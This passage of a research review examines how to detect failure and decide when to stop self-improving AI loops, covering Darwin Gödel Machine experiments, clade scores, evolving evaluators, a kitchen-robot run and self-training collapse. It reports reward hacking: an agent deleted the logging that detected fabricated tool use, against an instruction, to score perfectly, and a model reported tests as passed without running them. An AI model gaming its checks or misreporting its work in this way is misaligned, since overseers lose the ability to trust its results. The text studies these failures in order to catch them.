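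The filter needs time and competition to work. A designer can't know whether a new lineage will last until the interval is over, so any stopping rule based on the filter will react late. In a system like AIDE², which always edits the incumbent, every accepted version except the latest has a descendant, so persistence adds no information beyond the gate's decision. Persistence becomes informative when several lines of descent compete, or when the software tracks individual parts of the code that later versions are free to delete.

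López-Díaz and colleagues object that some of the MODES measures make sense only in Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs. They propose a measure, Ω, that doesn't require a list of components. It detects patterns that a system enters, stays in for a while and leaves for others. Ω approaches zero in the long run for a system that settles into one pattern, and it is also zero for a system that produces endless novelty in which nothing recurs.

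This treats recurrence as a good sign, which it may not be in a self-improving system. In Gurkan and colleagues' chains of rewritten programs, recurrence was evidence of collapse. Ω also needs a fixed description of the system's possible states, and an agent that writes itself new tools may reach states that its designer's description doesn't cover. Packard and colleagues identify this as a general problem, because statistics cover only the kinds of things someone specified in advance. They mention a partial solution from a study of patents, in which a learning algorithm identified new groups of technologies as the data arrived.

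### Running the control on a language-model loop

EcoLab's shadow takes almost no extra computation, because the software only shuffles numbers it has already calculated. A comparable test of AIDE² would need a second loop that accepted about seven of its 99 proposals at random. That loop would have to generate its own proposals, since each accepted rewrite affects what the agent proposes next. Each run would take days, and a single run would give only a rough idea of what chance alone can produce.

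The copy might also break down. A shadow species in EcoLab doesn't have to do anything, but an agent that rewrites itself has to propose its next rewrite. If the copy accepted a rewrite that stopped the agent from working, the control would end. The copy would therefore need a minimal criterion, such as accepting only versions that run.

The result would also be harder to interpret, because mutations in these simulated worlds are random, whereas a language model tries to propose improvements. If it often succeeds, the copy will improve without any selection. Subtracting the copy's progress would then measure what the gate adds, not how useful the changes are. A small difference could mean either that the loop is drifting or that the model's proposals are good enough to need little selection. Tests on fresh tasks would be needed to tell which.

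The simulations also provide almost no evidence about how much harm a missed failure can do. A robot that wandered out of the maze wasted some computing time, and a Flow-Lenia world that dissolved into chaos harmed no one, so it made sense for the researchers to let poor candidates continue in case something came of them. An agent with access to its user's email could do harm if it were allowed to continue in the same way.

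None of these studies of evolutionary activity used a language model. Gurkan and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the control, because it had no selection for usefulness. A full comparison would start a second loop from the same program, with a gate, and check which changes lasted longer there than in the ungated loop.

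## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

In the maze experiments, a search that kept unpromising robots found routes that a search for the best robot missed. Agents that rewrite their own code cost far more to run, but a few studies have recorded enough of the agents' ancestry to check whether their lineages also get worse before they get better.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The language model behind it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed, so the agent could change only the software around the model. Each iteration has four steps:

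1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's benchmark logs and suggests one new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts benchmark problems and enters the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

The choice of parent is random but weighted. An agent with score α and *n* working children has the weight

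*w* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

The first factor is larger for agents with high scores, and the second is larger for agents with few children. A childless agent that solves 50% of its problems has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047. After nine working children, the stronger agent's weight falls to 0.05, so the two are about equally likely to be the next parent. Every agent with room to improve keeps some chance of being chosen.

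Child agents are tested in stages to save money. Each attempts 10 problems, and those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two agents attempts another 140. A low score makes an agent less likely to become a parent but does not keep it out of the archive. The requirement to run and edit code acts as a minimal criterion, and about half of the children met it.

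Over 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. These scores are outdated because they depend on a model from 2024, but the comparison with simplified versions of the system is less so. That comparison includes a second benchmark, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The first agent scored 14.0% on it.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
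|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most. One bad rewrite became the starting point for every later one, and the system finished with the same Polyglot score it started with. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Gaps of eight points or more between the full system and the simplified versions are therefore probably not due to chance, provided the simplified versions' scores vary as little.

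Luck cannot explain the 30-point rise on SWE-bench either. If all of the roughly 40 working agents had been only as good as the first, the best score among them on 60 problems would have been about 11 points higher by chance. The improvement also carried over to another benchmark. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark, which was not used to develop it, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. Changing the model gave more mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original, but the agent from the Polyglot run beat the original by only 1.2 points.

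### Two dips on the winning line

Two of the best agent's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that stopped a line of descent whenever a child scored below its parent would have ended this one at iteration 4, before it produced the best agent, which scored 50%.

With such a rule, the run might still have found a good agent through another line of descent, but nobody has repeated it that way. The closest comparison, the version that always edits the best agent so far, finished about ten points lower.

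The rule would also cause many false halts through noise alone. If parent and child each have a 20% chance of solving each of 60 problems, the child will score below its equally good parent about 45% of the time. A lucky score is also harder for the next child to match, so after five generations with no real change, only about one line in 200 would still be running.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a drop in score makes an agent less likely to be chosen as a parent but does not rule it out. The selection formula gives an agent that scores 35% about two-thirds of the weight of one that scores 40% and has the same number of children. Tolerating lower scores carried little risk because every agent ran in a sandbox, isolated from other systems and under a time limit.

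### A perfect score that solved nothing

The same paper contains a clear case of proxy gaming. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result as text without running the command. For example, it might report that all the tests had passed when it had never run them. Zhang and colleagues ran their system for 150 iterations to see whether it could fix this behavior.

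The agent's software wrote special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. On each problem, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such fabrication and up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three problems, so the maximum was 2.

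Agent number 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging to detect fabrication better, then tried remedies such as removing fabricated results from the output. Zhang and colleagues found no gaming by this agent. Agent number 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check could no longer detect fabrication.

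A rule that ended the run at the first perfect score would have returned agent 114 and passed over agent 96. The score did not reveal the gaming. The evidence is in the edit itself, which anyone can read because the system records every change. Someone might have looked because the improvement was so fast, but a real solution could also take two steps.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself. They report more frequent gaming when the agent could see these functions, but give no figures. Hiding the functions did not prevent the deletion, probably because the agent could still edit the code that produced the evidence they relied on. The protected software that Wu and colleagues propose would therefore have to include the logging as well as the evaluator.

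### Judging an agent by its descendants

The dips raise the question of how well an agent's score predicts what its descendants will achieve. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that it predicts this poorly. They propose judging an agent by its clade, meaning the agent together with all its descendants:

clade score = problems solved by the whole clade / problems attempted by the whole clade

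The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by Thompson sampling on clade scores, which pool an agent's results with those of its descendants. In an invented example, agent A solves 30 of 60 problems and its three children solve 60 of 180, while agent B solves 24 of 60 and its children solve 96 of 180. A has the better score of its own, 50% to 40%, but B is the more promising parent because its clade score is 50% to A's 37.5%.

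To test the measure, Wang and colleagues compared predictions with the highest average score among an agent's descendants. For clade scores, they left out the agent's own results and the branch containing the best descendant, since these would have revealed the answer. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

| Basis of the prediction | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
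|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure from Robeyns and colleagues' agent | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Measure from the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade score | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

In the weighted comparisons, the older measures, based on an agent's own performance, explain only about 8–20% of the variation in its descendants' performance. The advantage of clade scores is less certain than the largest figures suggest. In the unweighted SWE-bench comparison, the correlations are 0.51 for clade scores and 0.44 for the older measures. Some of the advantage must also come from having more data, since a clade has more test results than any one of its members.

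Waiting for descendants has a price. A new agent has none, so its clade score is at first just its own score. Every child requires another rewrite by a language model, followed by tests. In the invented example, three-quarters of the tests were on children. Wang and colleagues do not give a separate figure for this cost, but they reduce it by testing agents one problem at a time and creating a new agent only when

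(number of tests so far)<sup>0.6</sup> ≥ number of agents

A budget of 800 tests covers about 55 agents at an average of 14 or 15 tests each. If every agent attempted 60 problems, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's first two stages, the same budget would cover 13 agents.

On SWE-bench, the new system's 800 tests took 517 CPU-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. This does not show that waiting adds no computing time, because the new system also runs rewrites and tests in parallel, which saves time however it picks parents. Its final agent solved 34 of 60 problems and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32, too close to rank the two methods. A longer run on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified provides better evidence of real improvement. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, and from 34.8% to 40.1% on problems from another benchmark that the search had not used.

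A stopping rule based on clade scores would cause fewer false halts after a single bad result, but it would do less to prevent missed failures. Descendants of agent 114 would probably have inherited the missing markers, and their perfect scores would have made its clade look excellent. Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of a clade's potential would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions, but they assume that only the final agent's performance matters, which leaves out any harm done along the way.

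### Evaluators that evolve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that suggests the next feature is fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved this step into the program that the agent can rewrite, so that it could also improve how it improves itself. In their main experiments, however, the agent could not change how the system picked parents or scored children.

Agents may exhaust a fixed evaluator or learn to game it, and tasks such as writing papers have no benchmark. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows evaluators to evolve, within limits. Its evaluators are agents, such as paper or code reviewers, that grade other agents' work.

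Each run is divided into epochs, and one fixed evaluator does all the grading within an epoch. Meanwhile, the system develops challengers to that evaluator and tests them against labels from outside the loop. It compares paper reviewers with real accept or reject decisions, and proof graders with marks given by people. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the incumbent only if it has a higher cautious estimate of accuracy, defined as the 5th percentile of the values that fit the evidence. A challenger that gets 9 of 10 labels right has a cautious estimate of about 64%, so it would not replace an incumbent that got 85 of 100 right and has an estimate of about 78%. After a replacement, the software erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

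Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer to a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model than those in the 2025 studies. The agent passed 82.1% of held-out problems on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator and 68.8% for the same model in a standard agent. At equal cost, the two searches performed about equally well. After that, the search with the fixed evaluator found no better coder, while the one with the evolving reviewer kept improving. As in the hard maze, the plateau came from the search rather than from a limit on what the agent could learn.

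Outside labels do not remove every bias. The paper reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the machine-written papers that each reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted machine-written and human-written papers at similar rates. It agreed with 80% of the real decisions, somewhat fewer than the lenient reviewer did. The method risks false halts because it rewards reviewers for rejecting every paper in the collection, including any good ones.

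The labels also constrain only the evaluators, not the work they grade. In a test of mathematical proofs, the evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a prover designed by people, but the graders included the system's own evolved grader. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed prover 4.08.

### A robot that never reached the top shelf

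Software is easier to test than a robot, and the results are more exact. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) let language-model agents improve the software of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents could write new skills and install other models, but only people could change the harness, which consisted of the tests, evaluators, memory and description of the robot's body.

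The gate accepted 57 changes. The robot attempted the main task 486 times and never succeeded. People made 113 repairs to the harness, about two for every accepted change.

The gate was too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. A change usually had to fix at least 60% of the recorded failures of a given type, but often only two were on record, so a change that fixed one of them was automatically rejected. In all, the gate rejected 119 changes that had fixed at least one recorded failure. It was too lenient when it tested changes on new scenes. If the robot already did well there, the required improvement was zero, and 22 changes passed without a single win or loss against the old version. Many of the differences the gate found were noise. When Wang reran 36 comparisons in which the old and new versions had differed, 16 did not give the same result again.

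The agents also learned the evaluator's mistakes. The evaluator counted an object as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. In 276 of the recorded successes, the robot had parked between 0.849 and 0.850 metres away, and the grasps that followed could not reach the object. Wang does not consider this deliberate cheating, since the agent met the harness's criterion.

Another fault made the record of rejected proposals misleading. Agents could request research into a missing capability, but the harness treated 88 proposals containing such requests as code, tested them, and recorded them as failed attempts. An agent that later read this history declined to work on one problem 15 times because it concluded that a request was already on file.

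Success on the main task would have been a poor basis for stopping the run. The robot never succeeded at it, so a rule based on success might have ended the run before round 16, by which time the robot had learned to look around for objects that were out of view. A rule based on accepted changes would have let the run continue through long periods without progress. The few successes on an easier task, placing an object in the sink, were mostly accidents. In 9 of 14 cases an earlier step had failed, and typically the robot had dropped the object, which landed in the sink.

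Wang explains with a simple formula why real improvements can leave the overall result unchanged. If a change raises the success rate of one step by Δ*p*, then

gain in task success = (chance of reaching the step) × Δ*p* × (chance of completing the rest)

Suppose that 10% of attempts reach the grasp and 20% of those that get past it finish the task. A change that makes grasping 30 points more reliable then raises task success by only 0.6 points, and the next 60 attempts have a 70% chance of all failing. In round 118, the gate accepted a better grasp that had won repeated comparisons on new scenes, and the next 60 attempts at the three kitchen tasks all failed. A rule that judged the change by those attempts could easily have triggered a false halt. Starting some tests just before the changed step would provide better evidence.

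In the last 20 rounds, three of the four fridge scenes always failed because the robot's vision models could find shelves but could not tell which was the top one. The agents kept adding geometric rules to identify it, until the skill had 3,056 lines of code. A small vision-language model picked out the right shelf in all four images that Wang tried. The agents switched to that kind of model only after a person suggested it, and the versions they built never ran on the robot because no skill called them. Progress had stalled, and more rounds of the same kind would probably not have restarted it.

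This was a single run without controls, and both the language models and the harness changed during it, so it cannot establish how much each fault mattered. It does show that a loop can keep passing its own tests for weeks without getting closer to its goal.

### Comparisons that few studies make

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined the evidence in 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Their search ended in October 2026. They found that 60% of the studies tested the result on problems that had not been used to select changes. Only 22% tested the results of two or more complete runs this way. A language model did much of the initial classification and overestimated both figures, which were 45% and 14% in a random sample that people checked.

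Repeated runs and unused problems matter because a noisy gate accepts useless changes. Chen and colleagues consider a loop in which no proposal is better than the original and the gate keeps whichever version has the highest score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent, 99 proposals will produce 4.2 acceptances on average, and the final score will appear to rise by about 2.5 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of seven points, chance alone would produce an apparent gain of almost 18 points.

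AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 rewrites. In this model, a loop making no real progress would accept at least seven in about one run in nine. The timing is stronger evidence that its progress was real. Lucky acceptances should become rarer as the score to beat rises. Only about 1.5 would be expected after step 20, but AIDE² had five. Real errors are not fully independent, so the comparison is rough.

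The evidence is thinnest for the claim that a system gets better at improving itself. Only four of the 26 studies that make this claim compared an earlier proposer with a later one from the same starting points and with equal budgets. Without such a comparison, the cause of a change in the rate of progress is unclear. Gains may shrink, for example, because the proposer has deteriorated or because the remaining problems are harder, and a stopping rule should treat these cases differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better over a whole run when its proposer could change than when the original proposer was kept fixed, but this comparison does not isolate the proposer's skill because the two runs soon had different agents to work on.

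Results from the few direct comparisons vary. In the MetaRSI system, the updated proposer added 7.2 points and the original 4.9. Srikanth and colleagues compared an agent discovered by AIDE² with a human-designed one, using three runs of each. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, a result they call inconclusive. Chen and colleagues did not count the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents*, because it moved the task-solving part of the agent along with the part that proposes changes. The November 2026 version of that paper reports a further test in which the proposing part accounted for nearly all of the benefit, but says the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

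Only 10 of the 90 studies report both the score that guided the search and an outside score for the same rounds. With both scores, researchers could test a stopping rule on a finished run and count how often it would have stopped the run wrongly or missed a failure.

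## Experiments with models trained on their own judgments

In experiments on language models that learn from their own answers, the system changes its own weights, guided by a proxy score that measures how well the model agrees with itself. Researchers usually record an outside score too, because they have the correct answers and withhold them from the model.

### A majority vote in place of an answer key

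Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model on mathematics problems without giving it any correct answers. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. For each problem, the software finds the most common final answer.
3. Every solution with that answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
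4. An update to the weights makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of two problems, and six of the ten agree in both cases. On problem A, the six are right. On problem B, they are wrong, and three of the other four answers are right. If each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer, the expected results are:

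| Round | Agreement with the majority, both problems | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 19% |
| 2 | 86% | 86% | 11% |
| 3 | 92% | 92% | 6% |

Training raises average accuracy if there are enough problems like A, and there often are, because a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 100%, whether or not it is right. They also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. Training changed whether the model's top answer was right on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave.

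The effects can spread to other problems. When He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems where its initial majority answer was almost always wrong, its accuracy on two sets of competition problems still improved. They suggest that training makes the model more confident in general, which helps on any problem where its preferred answer is right.

### Early gains and sudden collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by majority vote, using three different training sets, and tested it on three sets of competition problems that were not in the training data. The model's peak accuracy was roughly double its starting accuracy with each training set. With two of the training sets, majority voting did about as well as training on correct answers. With the largest, a collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached about 75% of the accuracy that training on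 correct answers eventually achieved.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on correct answers kept improving accuracy slowly. By step 1,200, the self-trained model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. This earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, make the same point about a model that answers 0 to every problem.

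Nobody could have predicted this collapse from agreement. In the example above, agreement rises identically on both problems. In the DAPO run, it jumped just as accuracy collapsed, so anyone who saw only the reward would have thought the model had improved sharply. High agreement is not a reliable sign of failure either. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, agreement soon levelled off at around 90%, and accuracy did not fall in three passes through the problems. A rule that halted training at high agreement would have stopped this run unnecessarily.

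Shafayat and colleagues needed only a small set of correct answers to find the peak. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped where accuracy on those problems was highest. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out set, so the version they chose was close to the best on all of them. However, all the sets contained mathematics problems, and other abilities, such as programming, might peak at a different time.

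Early stopping is a form of rollback, because software can detect a peak in the held-out score only after passing it. Training continues until the score has clearly fallen, and the designer then returns to the best saved version. Here the delay wastes only computing time.

Stopping after a fixed number of steps would be a poor substitute. He et al. trained seven models by majority vote with the same settings and recorded the step at which the share of correct rewards fell below 1%. One model reached this point at step 14 and another at step 195. They also tuned the settings of five methods that reward a model for confidence or agreement. Nearly all the settings eventually led to a decline, and the most stable ones delayed collapse only until about step 1,000.

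Another remedy is to fix the labels in advance. Shafayat and colleagues recorded the original model's majority answers and rewarded agreement with them. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as training on updated votes did at its peak. A model gains nothing by giving one answer to every problem, because its later answers don't affect the labels. The original model's mistakes remain in the labels, but the system can't make them worse. Wu and colleagues' ban on changes to the evaluator similarly protects agents that edit their own code.

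### How much exploration prevents collapse

A designer can also try to prevent collapse by rewarding variety. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how strong the incentive has to be. They use "exploration" to mean any part of the reward or training objective that keeps a model's answers varied.

Their simplest model has one problem with *n* possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, while exploration of strength *c* pulls the answers towards equal probability. With ten answers, there are three regimes:

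- If *c* is below 0.10, only collapsed states are stable. One answer ends up with more than 90% of the probability.
- If *c* is above 0.28, only the varied state is stable. All ten answers become equally likely.
- If *c* is between these values, both kinds of state are stable and the starting point decides the outcome.

The boundaries are 1/*n* and *n*/[4(*n* − 1)]. Between them, the exploration needed to stop a leading answer from taking over is

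*c* = [*n*/(*n* − 1)] × *M* × (1 − *M*)

where *M* is the leading answer's probability at the start and the other answers are equally likely. At this value, the effects of the reward and of exploration cancel out. Suppose that *M* is 0.2 and *n* is 10. Two random samples then agree with probability 0.111. The reward raises the leading answer in proportion to 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.111), or 0.0178, and exploration lowers it in proportion to *c* × (0.2 − 0.1). The two are equal when *c* is 0.178.

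| Leading answer's probability | Exploration needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.23 |
| 40% | 0.27 |
| 50% or more | 0.28 |

A designer who adds exploration only after an alarm may therefore need over 50% more of it than one who included it from the start.

The boundaries depend on the setup, so these values can't simply be reused as settings elsewhere. With a majority vote among 16 samples, for example, the boundaries move to 0.36 and 0.77. In this simple model, preventing collapse also leaves the system with no preference at all among the answers, because that is the only stable state in which answers vary. Exploration that treats all answers alike also can't correct a wrong majority, because it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

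For a more realistic test, Hwang and Hwang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. They chose the problems so that the model's most common initial answer was wrong on half of them. The model gave eight answers per problem, and an answer that appeared *N* times earned a bonus of −*c* × ln(*N*/8) on top of the majority reward.

The bonus needed to prevent collapse can be calculated from a group that has almost collapsed, with seven answers the same and one different. The seven each earn a reward of 1 + 0.13*c* and the different one earns 2.08*c*, so the different one earns more if *c* exceeds about 0.51. Hwang and Hwang set *c* to 0.6. They counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95% of the model's answers to it were the same. After 200 steps, at most 2% of the problems that could still collapse had done so, compared with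 66–79% without the bonus.

The bonus also raised the share of problems on which at least one of 32 samples was right, from 56.1% to 71.0%. But a single answer was right only 36.5% of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it and 35.4% before training. More variety is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. When Hwang and Hwang used a separate scoring model to choose among 32 samples, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The original model reached 60.3% with the same procedure, so neither kind of training improved accuracy when the scoring model chose the answer.

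A rule that halts a run for loss of variety would have stopped the run without the bonus, even though its single-answer accuracy had risen by almost 13 points. Stopping would be a mistake if the designer wanted a model that gives one answer per problem, but sensible if later rounds had to learn from the alternatives, because a correct answer that the model no longer produces cannot be rewarded.

The bonus strength needed also depends on when the training software adds the bonus. Many programs divide the rewards in each group by their spread before updating the model. When Hwang and Hwang added the same bonus after this division instead of before it, 62–77% of the problems collapsed. Their theory puts the threshold strength in that case at about 1.4.

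### Why more training problems can make collapse more likely

He and colleagues found that collapse depends on the number of training problems. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model by majority vote on random subsets of DAPO, with 32 problems per step for 600 steps. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller tests three times, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. These results come from one small model, one collection of problems and one length of training, so 128 is not a general safe limit.

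Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, cites these figures and proposes an explanation. In Ding's model, every problem has two possible answers, and the probability of each depends partly on a setting specific to that problem and partly on a setting shared by all problems. In a language model, the shared setting might be a tendency to give small numbers. When there are many problems, each problem's own setting receives only a small part of the training, but the shared setting receives all of it.

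If three samples vote, the average push towards a problem's preferred answer is

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

where *p* is the probability of that answer. The push grows until *p* reaches 79% and then shrinks. Suppose half the problems favour "yes" at 62% and half favour "no" at 62%, so that their effects on the shared setting cancel out. A chance shift towards "yes" changes these figures to 64% and 60%. The "yes" problems now push with a force of 0.065 and the "no" problems with only 0.048, so the shift grows. When *p* is above 79%, the same calculation makes the shift shrink.

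The outcome is a race. Each problem has to become confident in its own answer before the shared shift overwhelms it, and with more problems this takes longer. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

*N*<sub>c</sub> ≈ 2.6 / [λ² × ln(0.096/*F*)]

where λ is the strength of the shared setting's influence, 0.096 is the largest possible value of *F*, and the constant 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 62%, the formula gives about 500 problems, and the simulations gave 536. Doubling λ divides the number by four. Raising the starting probability to 70% increases it to about 1,900, and above 79% the model predicts no collapse at any number.

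Ding tested the idea on a small neural network that compared the sums of two groups of three digits. In one version, swapping the two groups always reversed the answer, so the network could not shift all its answers the same way. This version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared setting back, collapse returned, and almost every run failed once the setting was strong enough.

The theory was much less successful at predicting which networks were safe. Simulations calibrated on a network before training predicted the likely outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network should have been stable because almost none of its initial answers were in the uncertain range, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test the theory on a pretrained language model.

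Ding also found a failure that a check for identical answers would miss. A bonus for answering "yes" and "no" equally often across the problems kept the network from giving the same answer to everything. But the network learned an arbitrary rule that balanced the two answers, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

### Warning signs during training

A good warning sign appears early enough to act on and rarely appears in healthy runs. The signs in common use differ in both respects.

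| Sign | When it appears | Also in healthy runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls (less varied text) | Often early, sometimes never | Yes, as the model becomes more confident |
| Rewards become less spread out | Early, or as the collapse happens | Yes, when every attempt succeeds |
| Reasoning stops depending on the problem | Early in one set of experiments | Unclear |
| Reward rises while held-out accuracy falls | Once accuracy has begun to fall | Seldom, if the test is sound |

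Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's text is, and training software can record it with almost no extra computation. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that in most failed runs, measures such as entropy gave warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly broke down. Verma recommends intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, though only as a starting point. These lead times come from failed runs, so they do not show how often the same sign appears in runs that recover.

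*RAGEN* (2025), a study of agents trained on tasks such as the puzzle game Sokoban, also found that entropy often became unstable before rewards fell. But it describes a steady decline in entropy as expected when learning goes well, so a decline alone is a poor reason to halt training.

Some collapses do not reduce entropy. The DAPO model that answered 1 to everything wrote almost random text first, so its entropy was very high. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained in five rounds. Its entropy was 1.20 in the second round, before its outside scores collapsed, and 1.27 at the end of the fifth, when it had practically stopped learning.

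*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) explains that entropy can miss a failure in which a model writes varied text for each problem but uses the same set of stock phrases for all of them. Their test takes a piece of the model's reasoning and calculates how likely the model would have been to write it for each problem in a batch. If the reasoning depends on the problem, it should usually be most likely for the problem that produced it. With 64 problems, guessing would pick the right one 1.6% of the time.

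In their experiments, this measure fell before the agents' success rate did. Its best version had a correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. A correlation of 0.39 is too weak to justify an automatic halt but strong enough to prompt a closer look. The agents learned from task rewards, not from their own votes, but the measure should also detect a model that treats every problem alike.

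A narrow spread of rewards is ambiguous. The usual training methods rely on differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all the attempts earn the same reward, whether they all fail or all succeed. When a majority vote sets the rewards, zero spread means that all the attempts agree, which is what the training aims for. The spread can also narrow too late to give warning, as in one Sokoban run in *RAGEN*, where it collapsed together with the average reward near step 10.

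The form of collapse also depends on the reward. He et al. found that rewarding the total probability of a solution led to very short solutions, because every extra word lowers the total. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text. A monitor for repetition would miss the short solutions.

A growing gap between the reward and held-out accuracy is the most direct evidence of proxy gaming. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, the internal reward climbed from 0.24 to 0.66 over four rounds while scores on outside tasks collapsed. A statistic the paper calls polarization rose 3.6-fold one round before the collapse, but one series of rounds is too little evidence to set a threshold. Verma describes a run where the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Comparing the two scores regularly would have ended that run much sooner.

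The comparison is only as reliable as the held-out test. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 test problems changed when the test grew to 500. A gap can also come from a software fault, such as formatting prompts differently in training and testing, which causes the model to make many formatting errors in the test and none in training. A flat held-out score is weaker evidence than a falling one, partly because some networks generalise only after a long delay.

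The measure a stopping rule uses also matters. He and colleagues trained models to solve arithmetic puzzles and check their own solutions. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate, apparently because the models had begun to exploit weaknesses in their own checking. The rewards later became more accurate again, and the models' real success rate rose throughout. A rule that halted training when the rewards became less accurate would have ended a productive run, while a rule that halted it only when the real success rate fell would have let it continue.

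Entropy and reward spread take little compute to record, so a designer can use them to decide when to run an extra held-out test, and roll back the model only if that test shows a real drop in performance.

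## Evidence from continual learning

Even a real drop in performance may be temporary. Continual-learning researchers, who train neural networks on one task after another, can keep training after a drop and retest the networks on the old tasks to see which losses last.

Continual learning can cause two kinds of lasting damage to a network. In catastrophic forgetting, training on a new task destroys the network's performance on old ones. In loss of plasticity, the network gradually loses the ability to learn new tasks, even if it still performs the old ones well.

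Forgetting can be very fast. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, starting with 0 and 1. When they trained it only on the latest pair, accuracy on an earlier pair typically fell by more than 80 percentage points within ten updates and ended close to zero. Loss of plasticity develops much more slowly, and a test of old skills can miss it.

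### Networks that stop learning

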